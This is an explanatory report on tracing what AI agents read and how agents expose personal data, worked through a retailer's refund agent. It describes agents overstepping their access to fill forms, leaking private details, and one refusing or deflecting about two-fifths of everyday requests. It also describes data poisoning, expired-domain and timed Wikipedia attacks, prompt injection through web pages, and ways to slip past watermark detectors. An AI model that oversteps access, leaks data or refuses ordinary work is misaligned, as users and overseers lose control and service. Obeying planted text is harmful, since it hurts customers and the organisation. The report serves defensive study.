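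Limiting an agent's actions helps however the planted text reaches it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, restricting the agent's permissions and asking a person to confirm risky steps. The retailer could require staff approval for any refund above £100. This would stop a large fraudulent payment, but it would not stop the agent from recommending a replacement kettle praised only by its manufacturer under false names. Recommending kettles is a normal part of the agent's job, so the retailer would have to find out who wrote the praise, and signatures and source labels can only partly help with that.

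## How can an organisation trace and check what its agents use?

The retailer can check data before the refund agent reads it, record how the agent uses it, and hold any payment that depends on a source not authorised to trigger one. These methods are good at showing where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, but much worse at showing whether it is true. Methods for identifying AI-generated text are the least reliable.

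### Checks before use

For a model or dataset from outside, the simplest check is to ask the supplier what went into it. In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government security agency, advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system and ideally also the sources of its training data and its known limitations. The agency expanded the guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. In joint guidance from May 2025, the NSA and its partners suggest that buyers also ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset with 250 planted documents that nobody has noticed. The leading developers also keep the origins of their training data secret, so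 their buyers will get a partial list at best.

The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to keep external data on an isolated system until they have scanned it for malicious content. This suits a dataset that the retailer buys once, but an agent that searches the web reads a page seconds after finding it, so a list of approved sites is more practical.

Within its own records, the retailer can name one authoritative source for each fact, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between two values. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

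| Fact | Authoritative source | Oldest copy the agent may use | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Courier's tracking record | One day | Compare with the order table |
| Price paid | Payment records | None, so look it up each time | Compare with the order total |
| Refund rules | Policy document | Current version only | Confirm that the index holds this version |
| Product recall | Government recall register | One day | Match the model and batch number |

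Comparing sources catches errors but also creates work. Suppose the order table and the courier's records each have the wrong date for 1% of orders, and their errors are independent. Across 10,000 orders, staff will have to investigate about 198 disagreements, and the agent will act on a wrong date at most about once, instead of 100 times. If the order table copies its dates from the courier, the comparison won't catch any of the courier's errors.

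An organisation can use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes to its data. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character in the file gives a different code. The retailer could store the hash of its refund policy in the search index. Before using a passage, the software would compare the stored hash with the hash of the current document and reject the passage if the two differed. A signature also identifies who vouched for the file. The author signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version.

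Neither method can detect a mistake that was in the data from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that they verify data against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. If the clerk signs an order row that wrongly gives 2 May as the delivery date, the signature is still valid.

Hashes block one cheap way to plant training data. Some large datasets consist of lists of web addresses, not copies of the content. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the next developer downloads. According to the NSA, buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for COYO-700M, a dataset of captioned images, it could cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash for each item, the developer can discard any download that doesn't match its hash, although this also discards legitimate updates.

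Hashes can't reveal planted text that is already in the official copy. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone can make a false edit just before a page is copied, and volunteers may not remove it in time. The NSA cites an analysis that estimated attackers could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agency recommends copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them.

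Two of the guidance's other suggestions look weaker. Adding clean training data until it outnumbers the planted examples may not help much, because in the 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data. Trusting web data only if it appears on many sites raises an attacker's costs, but one owner can run many sites, as with the group of 18 AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan traced.

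### Marks on AI-generated text

Content credentials are signed metadata that record who made a file, the tools they used and any later edits. They work best when the file stays intact. If someone pastes a paragraph from the file into a web page, the credentials aren't copied with it. Software that extracts plain text for a search index usually drops them too, so an agent may not see them even if the publisher attached them.

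A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the model favours words from one half. Human writing uses favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose the watermarked model does so 70% of the time. In a text of *n* words with *k* favoured ones, the detector calculates how far *k* lies above the number expected by chance, in standard deviations:

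*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

For a 200-word text with 140 favoured words, *z* is about 5.7. A detector that flags texts with a *z* of at least 4 easily catches this one, and wrongly flags only about one human text in 30,000. But if someone rewrites half of the words, the number of favoured words falls to about 120 and *z* to 2.8, so the detector misses the text. It also misses a typical 25-word product description, for which *z* is about 2. A watermark is also hard to embed in a sentence such as "Returns are free within 30 days", because there are few other ways to word it.

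Detectors that identify AI-generated text by its writing style need no cooperation from the model's developer, but they miss much of the text from newer models, as the counts of AI-written web pages showed.

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market in August. Providers can choose to comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, under which marks should be reliable "as far as technically feasible". About 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

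The code relies mainly on signed metadata and invisible watermarks, according to CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. The legal news site Mondaq reported that, under a draft of the code, providers could use fingerprinting or logging where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and that the draft gave text as an example. With logging, a provider keeps a record of its outputs so that it can later confirm that a text came from its system. An agent would have to check every page with every provider, and a rewritten text might no longer match the record.

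Much AI-generated text will carry no mark even if every provider obeys the law. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines exempt short outputs such as captions, as well as source code, translations and standard editing. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports that signatories to the code must tell users not to strip metadata. But a site owner who wants machine-written articles to pass as human-written can ignore that instruction or use a model from a provider that doesn't mark its output.

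A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of human authorship, though a valid mark is far more informative. Suppose 35% of new pages contain AI-generated text and marks survive on a fifth of those pages. The chance that an unmarked page contains AI-generated text is then 30%, only slightly lower than the 35% for all new pages.

### A record from source to action

Once the agent is working, the retailer needs to know which data led to which action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "execution provenance" for a structured record of an agent's run. The record includes the documents, tool results and notes that the agent read, the steps it took, and the links between them. An ordinary log lists events in order, while execution provenance also records, for example, which database row supplied a value in a tool call.

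Such records often draw on PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). As She and colleagues summarise it, PROV has three components. Entities are pieces of data, activities are processes that use or produce them, and agents are the people or systems responsible for the activities. (A PROV agent can therefore be a clerk as well as an AI agent.) The claim that the refund agent wrongly refused because of the mistyped delivery date would look like this:

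1. A clerk (agent) enters an order (activity) and produces an order row with the date 2 May (entity).
2. The refund agent's software queries the database, using the order number from the customer's email, and gets this row.
3. A model call uses the email, the row and the returns policy, and produces the decision to refuse.
4. A tool call uses the decision and produces the order status "refused, out of time".
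5. The complaints agent uses this status and produces a polite refusal to the customer.

If the customer complains again, staff can follow this chain back from the refusal to the clerk's entry. When someone corrects the date, software can follow it forward to every decision that used the old date and reopen the claim.

A link in the chain doesn't mean that the source justified the action. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support, and give the example of a false memory that causes an action but supports nothing. Similarly, the refund agent's note about 40-day refunds influenced later payments even though the returns policy contradicted it. Wang and colleagues therefore define a second view of the record, called evidence tracing, which keeps the links where a source supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim, or supplies some of its content. If text flowed from a source into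 a claim but nobody has established whether the source supports it, the link is only a "candidate". An auditor who treated every candidate as support would approve claims that misrepresent their sources.

Current tools cover only parts of this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain. Few systems recorded detailed provenance and used it for more than one purpose, such as debugging and safety, and few reported any protection against tampering with the record. Nobody outside the team checked how the review classified the works. The review also started from 15 chosen works and followed citations from there, so it is better evidence of what these works lack than of what exists elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise says that methods for revealing every change to a dataset since its creation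 are still in development.

### Blocking actions without support

The same kind of links can stop an action before it happens. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which checks each tool call that could change something, such as a payment or an email, and ignores calls that only look things up. It asks three questions:

- Does the tool do something that helps with the user's request?
- Does the context supply the values in the call?
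- Is this the only action that the context supports?

The condition for values has a precise form. Let *a* be the set of parameters in the call with their values, and *E* the facts stated in the user's request or returned by earlier tool calls. The check requires that

for every parameter *p* with value *v* in *a*, there is some *e* in *E* from which *v* derives.

The value need not appear word for word in the context. If a user owes two months of rent at $850 a month, the context supports a payment of $1,700. The check skips values that the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email, so it can't catch a false promise to a customer there.

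The last question catches requests that are too vague. If a user asks the agent to "handle" a payment request, the context supports both paying and declining it, so the guard blocks both actions and the user has to clarify. The model that answers this question doesn't see the agent's proposed action, because seeing it might lead the model to rationalise it.

A language model answers most of these questions, so the guard offers no mathematical guarantee. The researchers compared it with a simpler judge that decides in one prompt whether an action matches the user's intent, and a version that puts the provenance questions in one prompt. They tested all three with 11 models on two benchmarks, using mostly vague requests from Agent-SafetyBench and office tasks from WorkBench.

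| Measure | Simple judge | Provenance questions in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs stopped, vague requests (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, office tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
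| Average cost per run | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.011 |

Most of the improvement in catching wrong actions came from asking about provenance at all. Splitting the questions into stages mattered more for avoiding needless stops on office tasks. The increase from 10.9% to 14.5% amounts to about one run in 34, so it is weak evidence either way.

Stronger models gained less from ProvenanceGuard. On office tasks, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of wrong actions with ProvenanceGuard and 2.3% as a simple judge, a difference of about three runs out of 62. But it stopped 13.2% of successful runs with ProvenanceGuard, compared with 45.2% as a simple judge. ProvenanceGuard took an average of 2.9 seconds per run with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

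For the retailer, the main cost would be staff time. Suppose the refund agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 200 are wrong, and both checkers have the same error rates as on the office tasks. ProvenanceGuard would catch about 163 of the wrong payments but also stop about 1,270 correct ones, so only one in nine of the cases sent to staff would be a real error. The simple judge would catch 135 wrong payments and stop about 3,060 correct ones. Model fees would be $110 for the guard and $30 for the judge, which is little compared with the cost of reviewing over a thousand cases. Stopping some of the correct payments might still be worthwhile, because WorkBench counts a run as successful even if the request was vague and the agent guessed correctly.

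GPT-5 reconstructed the agent's plan for each step, because the benchmarks didn't include one. The guard checks the choice of tool against this plan, so a tool call that fits a bad plan can pass. The guard is meant to catch honest mistakes, not attacks. It counts any value from an earlier tool result as evidence, including one that an attacker has put on a web page the agent has just read.

### Labels that travel with the data

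Suppose a web page falsely states that retailers must pay £80 in compensation to anyone with a certain kettle. If the refund agent then proposes an £80 payment, the amount can be traced back to the context. To stop the payment, the software must also check whether a web page is allowed to set the amount.

An organisation can trace and check what its agents use by labelling each piece of data with its source. Software outside the model adds the label when the data arrives, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label. The approach comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Wang and colleagues list several recent systems that use it to track untrusted data through agents.

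The retailer could use two labels, "company" for its own records and "outside" for everything else. A derived value gets the least trusted label among its inputs, so one outside input makes the result "outside". For the payment tool, the retailer then requires the amount, the receiving card and the refund rule to be labelled "company". The report of damage can be labelled "outside", because only the customer has seen the kettle.

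| Step | Data | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My kettle arrived cracked", with an order number | Customer's email | Outside |
| 2 | Price of £45 and the card that paid for it | Order database | Company |
| 3 | Full refund for goods damaged in transit | Current refund policy | Company |
| 4 | "Retailers must pay £80 in compensation" | Web page | Outside |
| 5 | Proposed amount of £125 (£45 + £80) | Steps 2 and 4 | Outside |
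| 6 | Payment of £125 to the customer's card | Steps 2, 3 and 5 | Held, because the amount is "outside" |

The software holds the payment at step 6, before the payment tool runs. A member of staff sees that £80 of the amount came from a web page, finds no such rule, and approves a refund of £45. The hold doesn't depend on the model recognising a trick, because the model can't change the label.

The order number needs a separate check because it comes from the customer's email, and a dishonest customer could quote someone else's order. The row would still have the label "company", so the software has to confirm that the email address matches the one on the order.

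Labels are easy to pass on when software does the arithmetic, but a language model reads all its context at once, so under a strict rule, everything the refund agent writes after reading the web page is labelled "outside". That includes the correct £45, and the software would hold every refund. The agent could instead request "the price on this order" without giving a number, so that the software copies £45 from the database itself. The retailer could also use two models. One would plan the steps without seeing any outside text, and the other would read the email and the web page but could only fill in fixed fields, such as the type of damage. This agent would be harder to hijack, but it couldn't change its plan if, for example, the email asked for an exchange.

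The software will still hold some legitimate payments. For example, it would hold the £80 compensation payments even if the manufacturer really had announced them on its website. The retailer could label the manufacturer's site as trusted, but the software would then also trust text from anyone who hacked the site or posted in its comments section.

Labels help less when the agent recommends a replacement kettle, because nearly every review is labelled "outside", whoever wrote it. The agent can tell the customer where the praise came from, or use only reviews from verified buyers.

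### What a record leaves open

Neither safeguard would catch the wrong delivery date, because the order row that contains it is labelled "company" and ProvenanceGuard would find a valid path from 2 May to the refusal.

It is also hard to establish which sources influenced a model's answer. The retailer could remove one document from the context and run the model again to see whether the decision changes, but this test can miss sources that repeat each other. If two web pages both state that limescale cracks a certain kettle, and either is enough to convince the model, removing just one changes nothing. The retailer may then wrongly conclude that neither page mattered. Testing every combination of ten documents would take 1,023 extra runs, and the model's answers can vary between runs. Influence from training data is even harder to trace. If the developer trained the model on another model's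 output, that other model's undisclosed sources are a further unknown, as Hohensinner and colleagues note.

Records can also be incomplete. A manager may approve an exception by phone, or the agent may rely on a note it wrote before the retailer began keeping provenance records. The software around the model should write the record, because a model can name a source it didn't use.

Someone may also alter the record to hide a mistake. One defence is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it:

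*h*₍ₜ₎ = hash(entry *t*, *h*₍ₜ₋₁₎)

If someone changes an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the retailer also needs signatures or a copy of recent hashes that this person can't reach. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it. These measures protect existing entries, but they can't prevent someone from adding a false one. Detailed records also hold a lot of personal data, which conflicts with the need to protect customers' privacy.

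### Which legal duties apply now

Unlike the security agencies' guidance, the AI Act is binding. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
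| Mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | Providers of generative AI systems | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Manage the quality and origin of training and test data | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Manage input data and keep logs | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The same dates |

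An ordinary refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so most of these duties would not apply to the retailer even after 2027. They would apply if the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the amended rules on training and test data. Providers must have suitable practices for recording where data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also document how they cleaned and labelled the data, look for biases and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. If a system doesn't involve training a model, these requirements cover only its test data.

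This article doesn't cover the records that an agent looks up on the job. Under a separate duty, the organisation that uses the system must ensure that this input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls the data, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This wording doesn't mention accuracy, so an applicant's mistyped exam result could meet both requirements and still lead to a wrong rejection. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the applicant challenges the rejection within that time, the logs may help staff find the typing error, provided they record which values the agent read.

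## How do agents expose personal and confidential data?

The records that let the retailer trace a refund also hold names, addresses and complaints, and the refund agent can pass these on at almost any step. In tests, agents often complete a task correctly but reveal information to someone who should not have it. In one recent test with office tools, this happened in about a third of tasks with the best agent and 94% with the worst. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked information.

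### Exposure before the final answer

A company that runs a chatbot can filter each answer before anyone reads it, but an agent can also expose data outside its answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, lists six points where data can leak: the queries an agent writes, the results it retrieves, the values it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, the notes it stores and its final answer. Data can also leak through logs.

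Suppose a customer emails the retailer about a cracked kettle. The customer asks the courier who collects it to wait at the door, because Parkinson's disease makes them slow to answer. The diagnosis could get out at any of these points:

| Point of exposure | What the refund agent does | Who might see the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Searches past cases for "Parkinson's" | Staff who can read the database's query history |
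| Web search | Looks for kettles that suit people with Parkinson's in the customer's town | The search company |
| Tool argument | Copies the whole email into the courier's booking form | The courier firm and the driver |
| Log | Runs on software that saves every prompt in full | Engineers and the company that hosts the logs |
| Stored note | Saves the diagnosis with the customer's name | Anyone whose later case retrieves the note |
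| Message to another agent | Forwards the full case to the payments agent | Anyone who can read that agent's messages |
| Final answer | Copies the manufacturer into its reply | The manufacturer |

An agent system can expose private data in an intermediate step even when its final answer contains none. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports such a case from an audit of real healthcare systems. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that contained nothing improper, but it sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The paper doesn't name the healthcare provider or report that any outsider saw the record, so the case documents exposure but not harm.

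They then ran 1,000 simulated scenarios with older models such as GPT-4o, in which one agent assigned work to others. Data that the task did not require appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7% and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Data leaked through at least one of these channels in 68.9% of runs, so a company that checked only the final output would miss about three in five of the runs with a leak. A single agent leaked data in its final output more often, in 43.2% of runs, so dividing the work among several agents reduced leaks in the final output but added leaks in shared memory and in messages between agents.

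An agent's web searches can together reveal a secret even if no single search does. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and the web. They had a language model guess the company's secrets from the agent's web searches alone. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth in a grocer's online traffic in 2020, then uses the figure 15% in a search about something else. Together, the searches suggest that traffic grew by 15%. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, the searches revealed at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. The model guessing the secrets saw every search, which a real outsider might not.

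Stored notes can also carry data from one user to another. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems shared by colleagues, includes cases where information reaches a second user through shared memory without anyone sending a message.

Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 families of benchmarks and found that each mainly tests one place where data is stored or moves, such as a database, a document collection or memory. An agent could pass every benchmark and still leak data that moves through several of these places. For example, it might read a diagnosis in a database, save it in memory and forward it to another agent a week later.

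### When sharing breaks a norm

To count leaks, researchers need a rule for which disclosures are wrong. Most of the tests below use Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the theory's five elements: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which covers how and why someone may pass the information on.

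| Element | The customer's email | The agent's message to the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer | The retailer's agent |
| Recipient | The refund team | The courier |
| Data subject | The customer | The customer |
| Information type | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | The customer offers it to explain a request | The agent passes it on without asking the customer |

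The refund team may read the diagnosis because the customer chose to explain the request to them. The courier needs to know that the driver should wait, but not why, so "Please allow five minutes at the door" would be enough. Sending only that note is also an example of data minimisation, which means using only the personal data that a stated purpose requires.

A filter that blocks sensitive words can't make this distinction. If it removes "Parkinson's" everywhere, the refund team may not understand the request. The filter would also miss breaches involving ordinary facts. For example, the customer's address belongs in the message to the courier but not in a product review.

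### Tests with office tools

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. All the data was invented. Each task had a list of details the agent should not disclose and the people it should not disclose them to. A language model drafted these lists and then judged each detail while playing three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed. A detail stayed on the list only if all three objected to sharing it. The researchers also had a model check the lists against privacy laws and policies, and made sure agents could complete every task without the protected details.

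In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent that uses GPT-6 Astra to write an email updating an engineering manager on the candidates for a job. The agent finds a background-check note about one applicant's criminal record from 2017 and includes it in the email. The manager is entitled to know the status of the applications, but not to see this record. The coordinator didn't ask for the record to be included, but did ask for a "complete and precise" email in the wording of the source documents.

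The table shows seven of the 12 agents. Each combines a model with a framework, the software that runs the model as an agent.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
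| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are useful for comparing agents but not for estimating how often ordinary office work leaks data. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage unnecessary detail and kept only tasks in which an agent with GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked something.

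Repeating tasks exposed more leaks, but they tended to occur in the same tasks. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a 32.5% chance of leaking data in every run of every task, it would leak at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks. It did so on only 46.0%. The retailer could therefore find many of its agent's leaks by testing its most common tasks, although a single run without a leak would not show that a task is safe.

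Agents protected information that looks secret much better than ordinary details that were inappropriate to share in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. By the same pattern, the refund agent would be more likely to reveal that a customer is abroad until Friday than to reveal their card number. That could still do harm, because a stranger would learn that the house is empty.

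Two earlier benchmarks test for similar leaks. PrivacyLens (2024) uses 493 scenarios to test whether models act on privacy norms as well as recognise them. The model receives a prepared record of an agent's earlier steps and takes only the final action. Some of the cases behind AgentCIScope came from PrivacyLens. AgentDAM (2025) has agents carry out 246 tasks on websites and checks whether they use or disclose private information unnecessarily. In AgentCIScope, agents have to find the information themselves and often move it between applications.

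### Long dialogues and long tasks

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak more in longer conversations. The study used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal details each. One agent represented a person and started a conversation with another agent playing a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. Pairing each person with the nine others in 49 situations gave 4,410 conversations. The agents ran on older open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

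Without privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode revealed 1.6% of the details it should have withheld in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage grows with conversation length, but it hardly changed in the other two models they tested at both lengths, staying at about 2.4% for Qwen3-8B and below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the six-turn conversations, leakage from most models peaked in the first or second turn and then declined, so the opening messages need at least as much attention as the later ones.

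There is better evidence that leaks add up over a series of tasks. Staab and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built PrivacyBench, a benchmark of 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails, calendar entries and notes arriving between tasks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six models, 89.5% of individual tasks but only 52.9% of whole sequences had no detected leak. If leaks were independent across tasks, about 51% of six-task sequences would have no detected leak, which is close to the actual result. With Kimi K2, the figures were 68.1% and 13.0%.

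Depending on the model, 86% to 92% of the leaks occurred in tasks where the agent did what the user wanted. Someone who only checks that the work is done would miss most of them. In a pilot with simulated data, a user asked an agent to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee. The agent told that employee about a covert investigation and the plan to cancel their access to company systems.

### Excessive access, extraction and later training

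The office tests mainly measure accidental over-sharing, where an agent has a good reason to read the data and passes on too much of it without being attacked. Data can also get out because the agent has too much access, an outsider extracts the data, or someone later uses it for training.

An agent with too much access can reach data its task doesn't require. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a web form asks for something the user has not provided. For example, a manufacturer's claim form might ask for a customer's date of birth, which isn't in the refund agent's case file. Rather than leave the field blank, as a clerk might, the agent may look in the customer's account, which it can open but has no authority to use for this task. Other details it reads there may also end up in the form.

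Cheong and colleagues simulated job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms, and reported an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. The forms encouraged people to add detail, so the figure applies to websites that ask for more data than they need. Some agents made up a missing email address instead of searching for it, which protected the user's privacy but made the form inaccurate.

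Access can also be too broad when an organisation adds other companies' software to an agent. Lahjouji and Colaco cite research that examined real third-party apps for language models and traced personal data to companies that users did not expect to receive it. The apps also often did not follow their stated policies.

An outsider can extract private data by planting an instruction for the agent to obey (prompt injection), or sometimes just by asking ordinary-looking questions. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that reveal whether a particular document is in a private collection, and others that make an agent disclose notes about other users. Dense retrieval represents passages as lists of numbers, which can also expose personal data because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text from them.

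Using an email to train a model later can break a norm even if the agent never discloses anything improper. The customer described the illness so that the courier would wait, not to help a company improve its model. Lahjouji and Colaco count use for the wrong purpose, or without consent, as a privacy violation even when no secret gets out. A model trained on the email may also memorise it and repeat parts of it to someone else. The tests above can't detect this because they examine only what an agent does during a task.

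### How the definition of a leak changes the rate

An agent's leakage rate depends on whether one counts the sensitive items it discloses or the cases in which it discloses any. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office cases, most of which contained four items that the agent should share and four that it should not. GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the sensitive items, but it disclosed at least one in 27.8% of cases. That share would have been about 38% if every item had leaked independently, so GPT-5 tended to leak several items in the same case.

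| Test | What counts as a leak | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The agent fully states a detail that it should withhold | Details | About 1–5% |
| Fu and colleagues | The agent discloses a sensitive item | Items | 6–27% |
| Fu and colleagues | The agent discloses at least one sensitive item | Cases | 16–51% |
| Staab and colleagues | A sensitive fact reaches someone with no right to know it | Tasks | 11–32% |
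| Staab and colleagues | The same, at least once | Sequences of about six tasks | 47–87% |
| Guo and colleagues | A protected detail reaches someone who should not have it | Tasks that had made another agent leak | 33–94% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Unneeded data appears in the final output | Runs | 27% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Unneeded data appears in the output, shared memory or a message between agents | Runs | 69% |

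The last row has the broadest definition because it includes data that only another agent in the same system received. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that such copies matter because companies store them and attackers may reach them. That is a good reason to avoid unnecessary copies, but a message that stays inside the system is less serious than one that reaches the courier.

Refusals can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague an update from a to-do list. GPT-5.4 leaked data on 18.8% of all requests and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.7%, but GPT-5.4 refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 only 1.7%. Among the requests they attempted, GPT-5.4 leaked data on 32.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 14.0%.

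People also disagree about the norms. A person who reviewed 157 protected details for Guo and colleagues agreed with 94.3% of the labels. In one disagreement, the reviewer thought hotel staff could use some of the guests' preferences to give better service. Preferences were the most frequently leaked type of information, so some of these "leaks" may be acceptable to the people concerned.

These choices can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest leakage of the six models in PrivacyBench and the highest of the 12 agents in AgentCIScope. The two tests compared it with different systems, and AgentCIScope's requests put more pressure on agents to answer completely. Gemini models also generated the PrivacyBench data and judged the results, which may have favoured a model from the same family. Staab and colleagues checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

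### Do more capable models leak less?

Agents that complete their tasks don't necessarily keep information private. In AgentCIScope, every agent completed at least 93% of tasks, but leakage ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Goel and Gurevych found a similar range among agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 14.0% of the requests it attempted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 98.3%.

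Several studies found that agents that did more of the task also leaked more. Sharma and colleagues call this link a structural feature of current agent systems. However, they measured performance by how many of the necessary details an agent shared, so an agent that shares everything scores high on both performance and leakage. Fu and colleagues used a similar measure and found a moderate correlation of 0.40. Claude Opus 4.7 is a clear exception, as it shared what was necessary in 81.2% of Goel and Gurevych's cases and leaked in only 13.7%.

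Fu and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning did not solve the leakage problem either, and that larger models sometimes leaked more. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model leaked less than the smallest ones, but Llama 3.1 70B leaked more than the 8B version. Reasoning models leaked slightly more than their counterparts without reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without.

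The behavior developers reward in training probably matters more. Gurung and colleagues found that training a research agent only to answer questions better made its searches reveal more. This makes sense because a more specific search often finds the answer sooner but also reveals more to an observer.

The software around the model also affects how often an agent leaks information. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks with Claude Code and in 43.6% with OpenClaw. The retailer therefore can't rely on a model's general benchmark scores, or even on a privacy score from another framework. It would have to test the complete refund agent with the tools, records and kinds of recipient it will have in actual use.

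## Which privacy safeguards do organisations need, and how well do they work?

The most effective privacy safeguards keep personal data away from an agent or remove it before the agent sends it on. In one large test, checking what agents planned to send prevented more than half of leaks, while instructing them to protect privacy made almost no difference. Each safeguard makes the agent slower, less useful or more dependent on staff. Data protection law also requires an organisation to have a reason for each use of personal data, and to be able to correct and delete what its agents have stored.

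### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent should be able to read no more than the person it is working for. The organisation can enforce this by having its software attach that person's permissions to every query, rather than giving the agent a master account. For the refund agent, the software would add the verified customer's account number to each database search. This limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the agent couldn't open another customer's order even if an email told it to. The drawback is that the agent can't check whether other customers have reported the same fault, unless the retailer builds a tool that returns only the number of reports.

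An agent with the same permissions as its user often still has more access than the task needs. In GapLeak, agents filled in forms with details from accounts they could open but had no authority to use. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *Data protection and privacy risks* against giving agents information just because it might be useful later.

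*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, which exposes every guest, or ask the organiser only about that employee. Similarly, the refund agent could have a tool that answers whether an order arrived within the returns period, rather than one that returns the customer's full order history.

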